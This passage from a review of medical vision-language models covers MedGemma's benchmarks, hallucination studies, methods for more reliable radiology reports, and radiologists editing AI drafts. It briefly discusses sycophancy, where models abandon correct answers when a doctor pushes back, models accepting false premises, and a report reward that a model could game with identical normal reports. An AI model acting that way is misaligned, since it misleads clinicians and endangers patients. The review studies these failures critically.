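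The new training data may partly explain the higher RadGraph F1. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, Google added about 606,000 chest X-rays with free-text reports from a hospital system in India, more than twice as many as MedGemma had from MIMIC-CXR. The decoder may have become better at turning the image vectors into findings, or only more fluent in the style of reports. We can't tell which from RadGraph F1, and the lower SLAKE score may also be due to phrasing.

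Radiologists could settle whether the prose improved by comparing reports from MedGemma 1 and 1.5 in a blinded study. Without such a study, the evidence that version 1.5 writes better reports is weaker than the evidence about MedGemma 1's reports. MedGemma 1 had a lower RadGraph F1, but a doctor read its reports.

### MedGemma 2

MedGemma 2 moves the emphasis from describing images to working with patient records. Besides searching those records, it can generate code for a clinical formula and cite the passages that support an answer. The published results follow that emphasis:

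| Test | Version | Gemma 4 (base) | MedGemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench, tasks in patient records | 26B | 81.3% | 86.3% |
| MedAgentBench | E4B | 48.7% | 53.3% |
| MedCalc-Bench Verified, clinical formulas | 26B | 66.2% | 72.8% |
| MedCalc-Bench Verified | E4B | 37.9% | 59.1% |

These figures, which 自由時報 reports from Google's announcement, compare each medical model with a general-purpose model of the same size, so they are good evidence that medical training helped on these tasks. The small model's gain on clinical formulas is the largest. On record tasks, the larger medical model failed 13.7% of the time, or about one task in seven, compared with 18.7% for the general-purpose model.

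Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026) reports that the small version scored 82.3% on MedQA, up from 69.1% for its predecessor. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of medical training, because the base model also changed from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4.

The result closest to free text comes from an internal Google test in which the models answered questions using medical literature and guidelines supplied in the prompt. Both versions were right more than 94% of the time. This is encouraging for a tool that explains guidelines to doctors, because the evidence is in the prompt and the doctor can check the cited passage. But we can infer little from it about radiology reports, where the evidence is in the image and there is no passage to cite.

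The compressed build of the small model is the version most likely to run without supervision, and it has the least evidence behind it. It needs only 4 to 5 GB of memory and works offline on a phone. Faisal (2026) notes in *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* that Google has published no accuracy scores for this build. Compression can change a model's output, so a clinic that relies on it would have to run its own tests.

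### Hallucinations in general and medical models

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) suggests that medical training may not make free text more reliable. The researchers tested seven general-purpose and four medical models on seven tasks that involve medical reasoning or finding biomedical references. They measured the share of responses without a hallucination, which they define as output that is false, illogical or unsupported in a way that could change a clinical decision.

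The median was 76.6% for the general-purpose models and 51.3% for the medical ones. The published test statistic implies that the general-purpose model scored higher in 27 of the 28 pairings, so the gap does not depend on one or two unusual models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 87.6% with an ordinary prompt, while MedGemma's results ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%.

Kim and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step before answering. This significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose above 97%, meaning at least three quarters of its hallucinations disappeared. But on medical images, Gu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning lowered the accuracy of nearly every model they tested. The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues used only text tasks, where a model could check its reasoning against the text it was given.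 With an X-ray, the reasoning may start from a misread finding.

Physicians then examined the remaining hallucinations and attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, not to missing knowledge. For example, a model might blame a drug for a rash that began before the patient took it. Training on more medical text might not correct that mistake, because the model may already know that the drug can cause rashes. This could explain why medical models gained so little from their training. But the physicians examined only the errors that remained, so their findings don't show that a small medical model already has enough knowledge.

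The comparison is useful to a hospital choosing between models it can use today, but much less useful to a developer deciding whether to train a model on medical data. The general-purpose group included some of the largest commercial models of the time, while the medical group consisted of smaller open models. To measure the effect of medical training on MedGemma, the researchers would have had to run the same tasks on Gemma 3.

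### Giving way to the user

A 2026 study of hallucination and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user) found that models that hallucinated less yielded more to user pressure. For example, if a doctor answered a correct description with "Are you sure? I think the effusion is on the right", such a model might change its answer even though the image was the same.

An invented example shows when this would matter. Model A gives 90 correct answers out of 100 and abandons 40% of its correct answers when a doctor challenges them. Model B gives only 80 correct answers but abandons 10%. If doctors wrongly challenge a share c of the correct answers, the numbers of correct answers left are

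A: 90 × (1 − 0.4c)

B: 80 × (1 − 0.1c)

A leads 90 to 80 when doctors challenge no answers, and B leads 72 to 54 when they challenge every answer. The models are equal when c, the share of answers challenged, is about 0.36. Most doctors won't dispute a third of what they read, so A would usually be the better choice. But the cases a doctor disputes are likely to be the difficult ones, where a second opinion is most valuable, and A's agreement on those would be worth very little.

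A model should sometimes change its answer when a doctor disagrees, because the doctor is often right. A fair test therefore has to challenge both wrong and correct answers. If it challenged only correct ones, a model that never changed its answer would look excellent even though it never corrected a mistake.

The finding is a correlation across models, so it doesn't show that reducing hallucinations causes sycophancy. Training a model to follow its input closely could plausibly reduce hallucinations and increase sycophancy, since the user's objection is also part of the input.

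### Where MedGemma leads larger models

Kim and colleagues' result does not hold for images. On several image tests, MedGemma 1.5, with 4 billion parameters, did better than Gemini 3 Pro, which Google's report groups with the large models. The table also includes Qwen3-VL 4B, a general-purpose model of about MedGemma's size. All scores are out of 100.

| Test | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Qwen3-VL 4B | Gemini 3 Pro |
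|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease, five grades | 76.8 | 41.9 | 63.4 |
| Tissue samples, multiple choice | 70.0 | 41.8 | 59.1 |
| MRI volumes, conditions | 64.7 | 49.6 | 55.5 |
| CheXpert labels | 48.2 | 33.5 | 51.2 |
| Skin conditions, four options | 73.5 | 68.0 | 84.0 |
| VQA-RAD, token F1 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 60.9 |
| MedXpertQA, text and images | 26.4 | 21.9 | 74.4 |
| MedQA, text only | 69.1 | 76.8 | 95.1 |
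| Chest X-ray reports, RadGraph F1 | 27.2 | not reported | 20.8 |

MedGemma's largest leads over Gemini are on retinal, tissue and MRI tests that draw on the same collections as its training data. For example, it was trained on about 199,000 retinal photographs from EyePACS, then tested on 3,161 others from that source. It was not trained on CheXpert or MedXpertQA, and Gemini scores higher on both. MedGemma's advantage may therefore come partly from having learned features of particular cameras, scanners and labeling habits. Google also adjusted MedGemma 1.5's prompts by hand using training and validation data, which could have raised its scores further.

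Familiarity can't fully explain these results, because MedGemma trained on skin photographs and on questions from VQA-RAD and still scored more than ten points below Gemini on both tests. On a third unfamiliar dataset, ChestX-ray14, it scored slightly higher than Gemini, 48.4 to 46.9. The kind of task also seems to matter. MedGemma does best when the main difficulty is recognizing a specialized visual pattern, and Gemini when the answer needs broad knowledge or reasoning.

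Writing a radiology report takes both recognition and judgment. The writer has to detect an opacity, then judge whether it fits pneumonia or a tumor and what the doctor should do next. MedGemma's lead in RadGraph F1 does not show that it combines the two skills better, since part of that lead probably comes from style.

### Separating training from size

Google compared MedGemma 1.5 with Qwen3-VL 4B, a general-purpose model of the same size, so size does not explain the differences in their scores. MedGemma scored higher on every test of image classification and image questions but lower on all six text exams, trailing by nearly eight points on MedQA. Qwen3-VL is not MedGemma's base model, so the results also reflect differences between the two companies' general training.

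Comparisons with the actual base model avoid that problem. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of Google's work on MedGemma, reports gains over Gemma 3 of 15.5% to 18.1% in detecting findings on chest X-rays and 2.6% to 10% in answering questions about medical images. Google had kept the datasets behind both ranges out of training, so these gains are stronger evidence than MedGemma's leads on datasets represented in its training data. Both ranges come from fixed-answer tests, with MedXpertQA used for the image questions.

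Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) were more sceptical in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. They tested seven medical language models and two medical vision-language models, including LLaVA-Med, against their base models on medical questions. They chose the best prompt for each model separately, because a prompt written for the medical model can put its base model at a disadvantage. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical language models were significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons, significantly worse in 38.2%, and tied in the rest. Neither vision-language model consistently beat its base model.

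These models are historical. MedGemma's encoder had far more medical training than LLaVA-Med's, which Li and colleagues kept frozen. This could explain why MedGemma improved on images and LLaVA-Med did not. On text, the 2024 result and the Qwen comparison agree. A general-purpose model has already been trained on a lot of medical text, so further training on such text adds less.

Model size strongly affects this kind of knowledge. Within the first MedGemma generation, increasing the model from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters raised the MedQA score from 64.4 to 85.3. Label F1 on MIMIC-CXR changed by about one point or less on either test set, and RadGraph F1 rose from 21.9 to 27.0. Kim and colleagues compared small medical models with large general ones on text tasks, where size matters most, so the 25-point gap they found probably reflects size more than medical training.

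The effect of medical training on written reports is much less certain. McLaughlin and colleagues compared MedGemma with Gemma at the same size, but only on questions about one disease at a time. Doctors have graded reports by Med-PaLM M and MedGemma 1, but neither evaluation included reports by the base model. Having the same radiologists grade MedGemma and Gemma reports on the same X-rays, without knowing which model wrote each one, could show whether the extra training reduced false statements or only made the text sound more like a radiologist's.

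## Methods for making generated text more reliable

Training on medical data has not clearly made written reports more accurate, so researchers have tried more specific remedies. These can change how a model learns, how it generates text, how the text is processed afterwards, or how a doctor uses it. Most published gains from new training methods are improvements in automatic scores, and few of these studies had experts read the text.

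### Learning from corrected mistakes

In *Hallucination-Aware Multimodal Benchmark for Gastrointestinal Image Analysis with Large Vision-Language Models*, Khanal, Pokhrel and colleagues trained models on mistakes that doctors had marked. GPT-4o first described 1,816 endoscopy images of the digestive tract, using a prompt that covered 12 questions on topics such as polyps, bleeding and instruments. Gastroenterologists then marked each sentence as hallucinated or not and corrected the false ones. Only 30.4% of GPT-4o's descriptions were entirely correct.

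The researchers fine-tuned four open models in two ways. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learned to write the corrected description. In "hallucination-aware" fine-tuning, it learned to label the false sentences and then rewrite them. ChatGPT extracted answers to the 12 questions from each text and compared them with the experts' answers. The results for LLaVA 1.6 were:

| Text | ROUGE-L | Questions answered correctly | Expert's grade (1 to 5) |
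|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA before fine-tuning | 0.26 | 50.9% | 1.90 |
| LLaVA, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.54 | 83.1% | 3.24 |
| LLaVA, hallucination-aware | 0.89 | 90.9% | 3.36 |
| GPT-4o's uncorrected descriptions | 0.87 | 86.0% | not graded |

The rise in ROUGE-L from 0.54 to 0.89 suggests that the hallucination-aware model edits GPT-4o's description instead of writing its own. The reference texts are corrected versions of the same descriptions, so an edited copy would overlap with them heavily. If so, the fairer comparison is with the uncorrected descriptions. The share of correct answers rose from 86.0% to 90.9%, so errors fell by about a third.

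The expert's grade rose by only 0.12 points. This difference could be chance, because one expert graded 30 responses per model, and repeated grades of the same response varied by about 11%. The sentence labels also can't capture omissions, because they apply only to sentences the model wrote. The 12 questions reduce this problem, but only for the topics they cover.

The study also compares short answers with free text on the same images, which is rare. When the researchers fine-tuned LLaVA to answer the 12 questions directly, it got 87.9% right, compared with 83.1% when ChatGPT extracted the answers from LLaVA's descriptions. But the extraction introduced false content 4.3% of the time, which could explain most of the difference.

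### Borrowing from a better image encoder

Chang, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Enhancing Medical Large Vision-Language Models via Alignment Distillation*, tried to improve the visual information inside the decoder. Their method, MedAlign, uses a medical image-text encoder called UniMed-CLIP as a teacher for LLaVA-Med v1.5 and for HuatuoGPT-Vision, another medical model. It leaves the models' own encoders in place and adds two terms to the training loss:

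L = L_text + α × L_vis + β × L_att

L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next word, and α and β set the weight of the new terms. To calculate L_vis, the software divides the image into N patches and measures how similar each pair of patches is, both in the teacher (Sᵉ) and in the model being trained (Sˣ):

L_vis = (1/N²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (Sᵉᵢⱼ − Sˣᵢⱼ)²

If the teacher's vectors for two patches of liver are alike and those for liver and spine differ, this term pushes the model towards the same pattern. L_att does something similar for the attention weights, which determine how much each patch contributes to a calculation.

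On MIMIC-CXR, LLaVA-Med reached a RadGraph F1 of 10.9, compared with 9.9 using the best alternative method, and HuatuoGPT-Vision reached 12.8, compared with 11.8. The F1 for labels extracted from the reports was higher by 0.7 and 1.4 points, respectively. These gains are small, and all the measurements are automatic. The RadGraph scores are also less than half of MedGemma 1.5's 27.2, although the test images may differ.

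Chang and colleagues also conclude that open-ended answers benefit most from better visual alignment. LLaVA-Med's results on VQA-RAD fit this conclusion. It gained 2.7 points over standard decoding (beam search) on open questions and 0.4 on closed ones. HuatuoGPT-Vision showed the opposite pattern, gaining nothing on open questions and 2 points on closed ones.

### Rewarding correct reports

Reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions weakened visual grounding in the experiments with Qwen2.5-VL. To use reinforcement learning for report writing, developers must also decide how to compute a reward from a whole text.

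*REVA-PO* (2026) found that using the accuracy of a report's labels as the training score consistently made training collapse early. The researchers generated four reports for each of 2,130 MIMIC-CXR cases, and label F1 varied widely among the four, probably because the score moves in large steps. If the radiologist's report has two positive labels and the model's report has only one of them, F1 is 0.67. Changing "effusion" to "no effusion" can lower it to zero. The researchers used BLEU instead, although it agreed poorly with radiologists in the studies described earlier.

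*DobicVLM* (2026) uses a reward made up of four parts:

R = 0.30 × headings + 0.30 × checklist + 0.35 × wording + 0.05 × length

The model gets the heading score for using the expected section headings. The checklist score is the share of listed anatomical terms that the report mentions. The wording score is the ROUGE-L overlap between the model's impression and the radiologist's. The length score falls if the report is too short or too long.

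A model could score 0.65 out of 1 by writing the same tidy, normal report for every patient. The checklist rewards mentioning every structure, which helps with one kind of omission. But "The costophrenic angles are clear" earns the same credit whether or not fluid has collected in those angles, where the diaphragm meets the ribs.

*SDR* (2026) removes one effect of style from the reward by treating the findings as an unordered set. A model is not penalized for describing the effusion before the heart.

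### Training on labels and reports together

Vasilyev (2025), in *Multitask Learning for Medical Image Report Generation with Structured Table Integration*, tested whether training LLaVA-OneVision 7B on both disease classification and report writing would improve its reports on MIMIC-CXR. The reports did not meaningfully improve, and their RadGraph F1 stayed below 0.15, even though the model classified diseases reasonably well, with a macro F1 of 0.45 to 0.46. In a qualitative review, 8% of the reports were completely accurate, 29% contained a hallucinated major finding, and 35% left out a critical abnormality.

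Joint training adds the classification loss to the text-generation loss, and a model can lower the first without changing what the decoder writes. No term in the sum penalizes a report for contradicting the model's own labels. Vasilyev attributes the poor reports to fundamental limits of the architecture, but a thesis on one adapted model can't support so broad a claim. The results do show that the same training run can produce decent label scores and very poor reports.

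A more direct approach is to give the report generator the labels. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes Janus-Pro-CXR, which feeds a separate expert model's diagnoses into the report generator. On X-rays from 27 Chinese hospitals, its RadGraph F1 was 58.6. Experts graded 300 of its reports from the same collection and gave them an average quality score of 3.22, compared with 1.70 for GPT-4o. Junior radiologists working without AI scored 4.12 in a later part of the study. The published results don't isolate the effect of the added diagnoses. If the expert model misses a fracture, the report generator also receives misleading input.

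### Changing how the model chooses words

Some methods leave the model unchanged and adjust the probabilities while it writes. Visual contrastive decoding runs the model twice, with the real image v and a distorted copy v′, and favours words that the real image makes more likely:

score(word) = (1 + α) × log p(word | v) − α × log p(word | v′)

In the earlier example, the patient had an effusion, but after "There is" the model gave "no" a probability of 0.6 and "a" 0.4. Suppose these probabilities are 0.85 and 0.15 with the distorted image. With α = 1, the adjusted weights are 0.6²/0.85 ≈ 0.42 for "no" and 0.4²/0.15 ≈ 1.07 for "a", so the model now reports the effusion. But it would also report an effusion if a harmless shadow on the X-ray had raised the probability of "a" by the same amount.

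Chang and colleagues compared this method with always choosing the most likely next word. The method lowered RadGraph F1 in three of four tests, including a drop from 11.8 to 10.7 for HuatuoGPT-Vision on MIMIC-CXR. If a model's vectors contain little information about a finding, the method has little visual evidence to amplify.

### Linking findings to regions

A model can link each finding to a box on the image, so a doctor can check the place the sentence describes. Developers score the box by its intersection over union (IoU), the area that the model's box and the reference box share divided by the total area they cover. If the model's box is the right size but sits half its width too far to one side, the IoU is 1/3.

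*Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two rewards for training a model, a location reward for finding the right region and a factual reward for describing it correctly. The researchers also varied how much the model's predicted box had to overlap the correct one, measured by intersection over union (IoU), before the description could earn its reward. The model trained with only the factual reward did worst on most metrics, behind even the model trained with neither reward. Using only the location reward worked almost as well as using both. The researchers suggest that factual feedback alone can reinforce false links between text and regions. For example, a model might earn a reward for reporting an opacity while relying on the wrong part of the lung.

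Bounding boxes on the image make the findings stated in a report easier to check. They don't reveal a nodule that the report omits, and a sentence such as "No pneumothorax" doesn't correspond to any single region.

### Filling in a template

A template gives each part of the report its own field, so a reader can see at once if the field for the pleura is empty. Fahrner and Rajpurkar (2025) built such a system for CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. A detector trained on more than 280,000 scans checks for 63 findings, and software writes the results into a structured draft. This design limits invented findings to the detector's false positives, but the draft will omit any disease not covered by the 63 findings.

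Language models can also move an existing report into a template. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), radiology residents found content not supported by the original in 5 of 513 X-ray reports and 6 of 407 CT reports. Omissions were a bigger problem. Among the 100 reports with the lowest similarity scores, the main error was incomplete transcription in 63, wrong or misplaced text in 29 and hallucination in 4. Missing text lowers similarity, so choosing reports this way probably overstated the share of omissions.

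### Retrieving guidelines

Retrieval gives a model relevant documents to use in its answer. Lee and colleagues wanted MedGemma to describe medical images so that software could use the descriptions to search Malaysia's clinical guidelines. To create training data, they had GPT-5 write captions for retinal photographs, skin lesions and chest X-rays. They kept the 1,676 captions for which GPT-5's diagnosis matched the dataset's label, and trained MedGemma 4B on 1,173 of them.

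They tested it on 168 others. Faithfulness is the share of statements in MedGemma's caption that GPT-5's caption supports, according to an LLM judge:

| Images | Correct diagnosis, before | After | Faithfulness, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina (50) | 52% | 62% | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Skin (68) | 9% | 43% | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Chest X-ray (50) | 42% | 52% | 0.40 | 0.53 |

Both kinds of score improved, but even after training, GPT-5's captions did not support 43% to 55% of the statements. Some of those statements may have been true of the image, since the judge compared only text. The judge could also have accepted false statements, because the researchers filtered GPT-5's captions by diagnosis alone, and a caption with the right disease and an invented detail could become a reference. The test included only images that GPT-5 had diagnosed correctly, which probably made it easier than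 ordinary practice.

Lee and colleagues did not test the guideline search itself. Retrieval could correct a false statement about treatment, but it cannot correct a misread image. If the caption misidentifies a melanoma as a harmless mole, the system may retrieve accurate advice about moles and cite it properly. MedGemma 2's citations of supplied documents have the same limitation.

### Checking the finished report

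The cheapest check looks for contradictions and other errors in the text alone. For *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), two radiologists reviewed 200 errors that the trained models had flagged in real reports, 50 of each type:

| Type of error | Both radiologists agreed | At least one agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 24% | 62% |
| Interval change | 30% | 92% |
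| Left or right | 60% | 76% |
| Transcription | 84% | 96% |

These percentages measure only how often a flag was right, so they don't show which errors the models missed. The large gaps between the columns show how often the radiologists disagreed. General-purpose models without special training or worked examples seem unsuitable for this job, as Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues found in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (2026).

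Checking a report's text for contradictions can detect when an effusion is described as left-sided in the findings but right-sided in the impression. If the report names the wrong side throughout, or never mentions the effusion, there is no contradiction to detect.

Software can compare each statement in a generated report with a classifier's output for the same image. This can catch false findings, but an omitted finding has no statement to check. RadRef's scoring rule has this weakness, since it gives zero to any finding that the report does not mention. To catch omissions, the software must also search the report for each of the classifier's positive findings.

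The European Society of Radiology's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs* describes a system that checks X-rays for missed findings after radiologists have finished their reports. Among 25,104 X-rays, the study confirmed clinically relevant missed findings in 0.1%, or about 25. Most were lung nodules, pneumothoraces and consolidations. The true number could be higher, because this figure includes only those the system flagged. A classifier used to check generated reports might miss the same nodules as the report-writing model if the two share an encoder.

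### Comparing several drafts

At a temperature above zero, a model can write different reports for the same image, and software can keep only the findings that most of them mention. In an invented example, the model writes five drafts for each of three patients:

| Patient | Chance that one draft reports a nodule | At least three of five | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a nodule that is hard to see | 30% | 16% | 83% |
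| Has no nodule; the model sometimes invents one | 20% | 6% | 67% |
| Has no nodule; the model consistently misreads a rib | 90% | 99% | almost 100% |

Keeping only the findings that most drafts agree on removes most of the occasional inventions, but it also halves the chance that the report will mention the real nodule and makes the consistent mistake slightly more likely to appear. Agreement between drafts measures how stable the model's answer is, not whether it is correct.

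A hospital could instead send a case to a radiologist whenever any draft mentions a nodule. This would catch 83% of hard-to-see nodules like the one in the example, but it would also raise many false alarms. Disagreement between drafts is therefore more useful as a warning than as a reason to delete a finding.

### Declining to answer

*MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models decline to answer when a question or image makes a proper answer impossible. Radiologists prepared 300 cases and wrote questions with false premises, such as one asking for the size of a pneumothorax that was not there. Each question had five options, one of which was to reject the premise or decline to answer.

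| | Correct on ordinary questions | Accepted a false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 95.3% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.7% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.0% | 22.3% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B | 55.3% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0% | 36.8% |
| LLaVA-Med v1.5 | 43.3% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% | 53.0% |

GPT-5.5 was more accurate than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on ordinary questions but accepted many more false premises. In earlier experiments, GPT-4o often refused to answer when an image was missing, yet it accepted more than half of the false premises. Recognizing that an image is missing therefore seems to be a different skill from recognizing that an image contradicts the question. The human figures come from a single radiologist, but the gap between the radiologist and the models is too large for that to explain most of it.

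Another test covered the relevant part of each image, so the correct response was to decline to answer. Gemini 3 Flash was 41 points more accurate when given only that part than when given only the rest of the image. The model clearly used the evidence when it was available, but it often answered without it.

These rates may be better than models would achieve in free text, where declining isn't a listed option. Refusing more often is not always an improvement, because a model that declined every question would never accept a false premise but would be useless. A hospital can handle the simplest failure without relying on the model, by using ordinary software to reject requests that arrive without an image.

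### Time saved when radiologists edit drafts

All these methods leave errors for a doctor to find, and the number varies greatly between models. In a debate reported by the Radiological Society of North America, the radiologist Eun Kyoung Hong gave hallucination rates from 5% to 55% for different chest X-ray models, with 28% to 67% of reports acceptable. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) describes a study in which 88.4% of AI reports were acceptable, a rate similar to that of radiologists' reports, but fewer were usable without revision.

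*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) studied AI-drafted X-ray reports in routine use at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system in the United States. The model receives the current X-ray, an earlier one, and the radiologist's name, which lets it imitate that person's style. Radiologists used the drafts for 11,980 X-rays between November 2023 and April 2024, and the average time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds.

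The number of word changes typically equalled 31% of the draft's length for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays. Some of these edits would have been stylistic, so the percentages are not error rates.

Janus-Pro-CXR produced a similar time saving in a prospective study of 296 patients, in which junior radiologists edited its drafts and senior radiologists reviewed the results. Two other evaluations found larger savings. The first, in *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*, timed an experienced neuroradiologist on 30 cases. The second was a chest X-ray study, reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, whose corresponding author had an employment relationship with the model's developer.

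| Evaluation | Seconds without AI | Seconds with AI | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 189 | 160 | 16% |
| Janus-Pro-CXR | 148 | 121 | 18% |
| Brain tumor MRI | 86 | 56 | 35% |
| Chest X-rays in the review | 34 | 20 | 42% |

The two studies in live clinical work found the smaller savings. Reports in daily practice may need checks and edits that a reading test doesn't require, so hospitals should probably plan for the smaller savings.

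Another study by Hong found that drafts reduced reading time by about a quarter (Applied Radiology, *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times*, 2025). Five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays, and the share of drafts they approved without changes rose over time (Radiology Business, *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*). Hong and colleagues interpret this as growing confidence. If the drafts did not improve during the study, it could also mean that the radiologists were checking them less carefully.

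### Errors caught and errors let through

At Northwestern, reviewers graded 800 reports, half of them written with the model's drafts, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or in the rate of omissions. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the 11,980 reports written with drafts and 16 of the 11,980 earlier reports written without them. These results suggest that the drafts did not cause a large increase in errors, but the review was too small to rule out a modest increase in rare, serious ones, and the corrections cover only mistakes that somebody noticed.

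The researchers also tested whether software could identify urgent cases by searching the drafts for unexpected pneumothoraces. It did not alert doctors during the test. The software flagged 24 of the 33 that radiologists had reported and called the clinical team about. In eight of the nine it missed, the radiologist had described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain, while the draft had stated that there was no significant one. A radiologist editing such a draft would have to notice the pneumothorax and delete the sentence denying it. The count of 33 comes from the radiologists' reports, so it excludes any pneumothorax that both they and the model missed.

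More recent results suggest that AI drafts can reduce errors. Aidoc, a medical AI company, tested its drafting system, First Read, on more than 20,000 cases. *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that blinded reviewers found discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports written with drafts and 4.4% of those written without them. For chest X-rays, the figures were 3.3% and 4.8%. Junior radiologists also wrote better reports with Janus-Pro-CXR, with an average quality score of 4.36 compared with 4.12 without it.

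Aidoc's results are preliminary and come from the developer, but the number of cases and the blinded review make them worth taking seriously. However, they are averages and don't show how radiologists perform when the draft is wrong.

The best evidence on that question comes from *Augmentation or erosion*, in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested categories for 50 mammograms. Inexperienced readers had an accuracy of 79.7% when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. The readers saw a category, not a written report, and the suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases. Fluent text might be more persuasive than a category, or its details might make errors easier to notice, but the review found no direct test of either possibility.

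Researchers can put known errors into draft reports and measure how often radiologists leave them uncorrected. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) describes a pilot study that did this. GPT-4 wrote the simulated drafts, and half the cases contained one to three inserted errors. The study had only three readers, too few to estimate how often radiologists in general would leave such errors uncorrected.

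An invented example shows why the average is not enough. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses 10% of lung nodules. With drafts that mention 80% of the nodules, the radiologist misses 2% of those the draft mentions and 25% of those it leaves out. The overall share missed is

0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.066

The drafts reduce missed nodules from 10% to 6.6%, so most patients benefit. But when a draft omits a nodule, the radiologist now has a 25% chance of missing it too.
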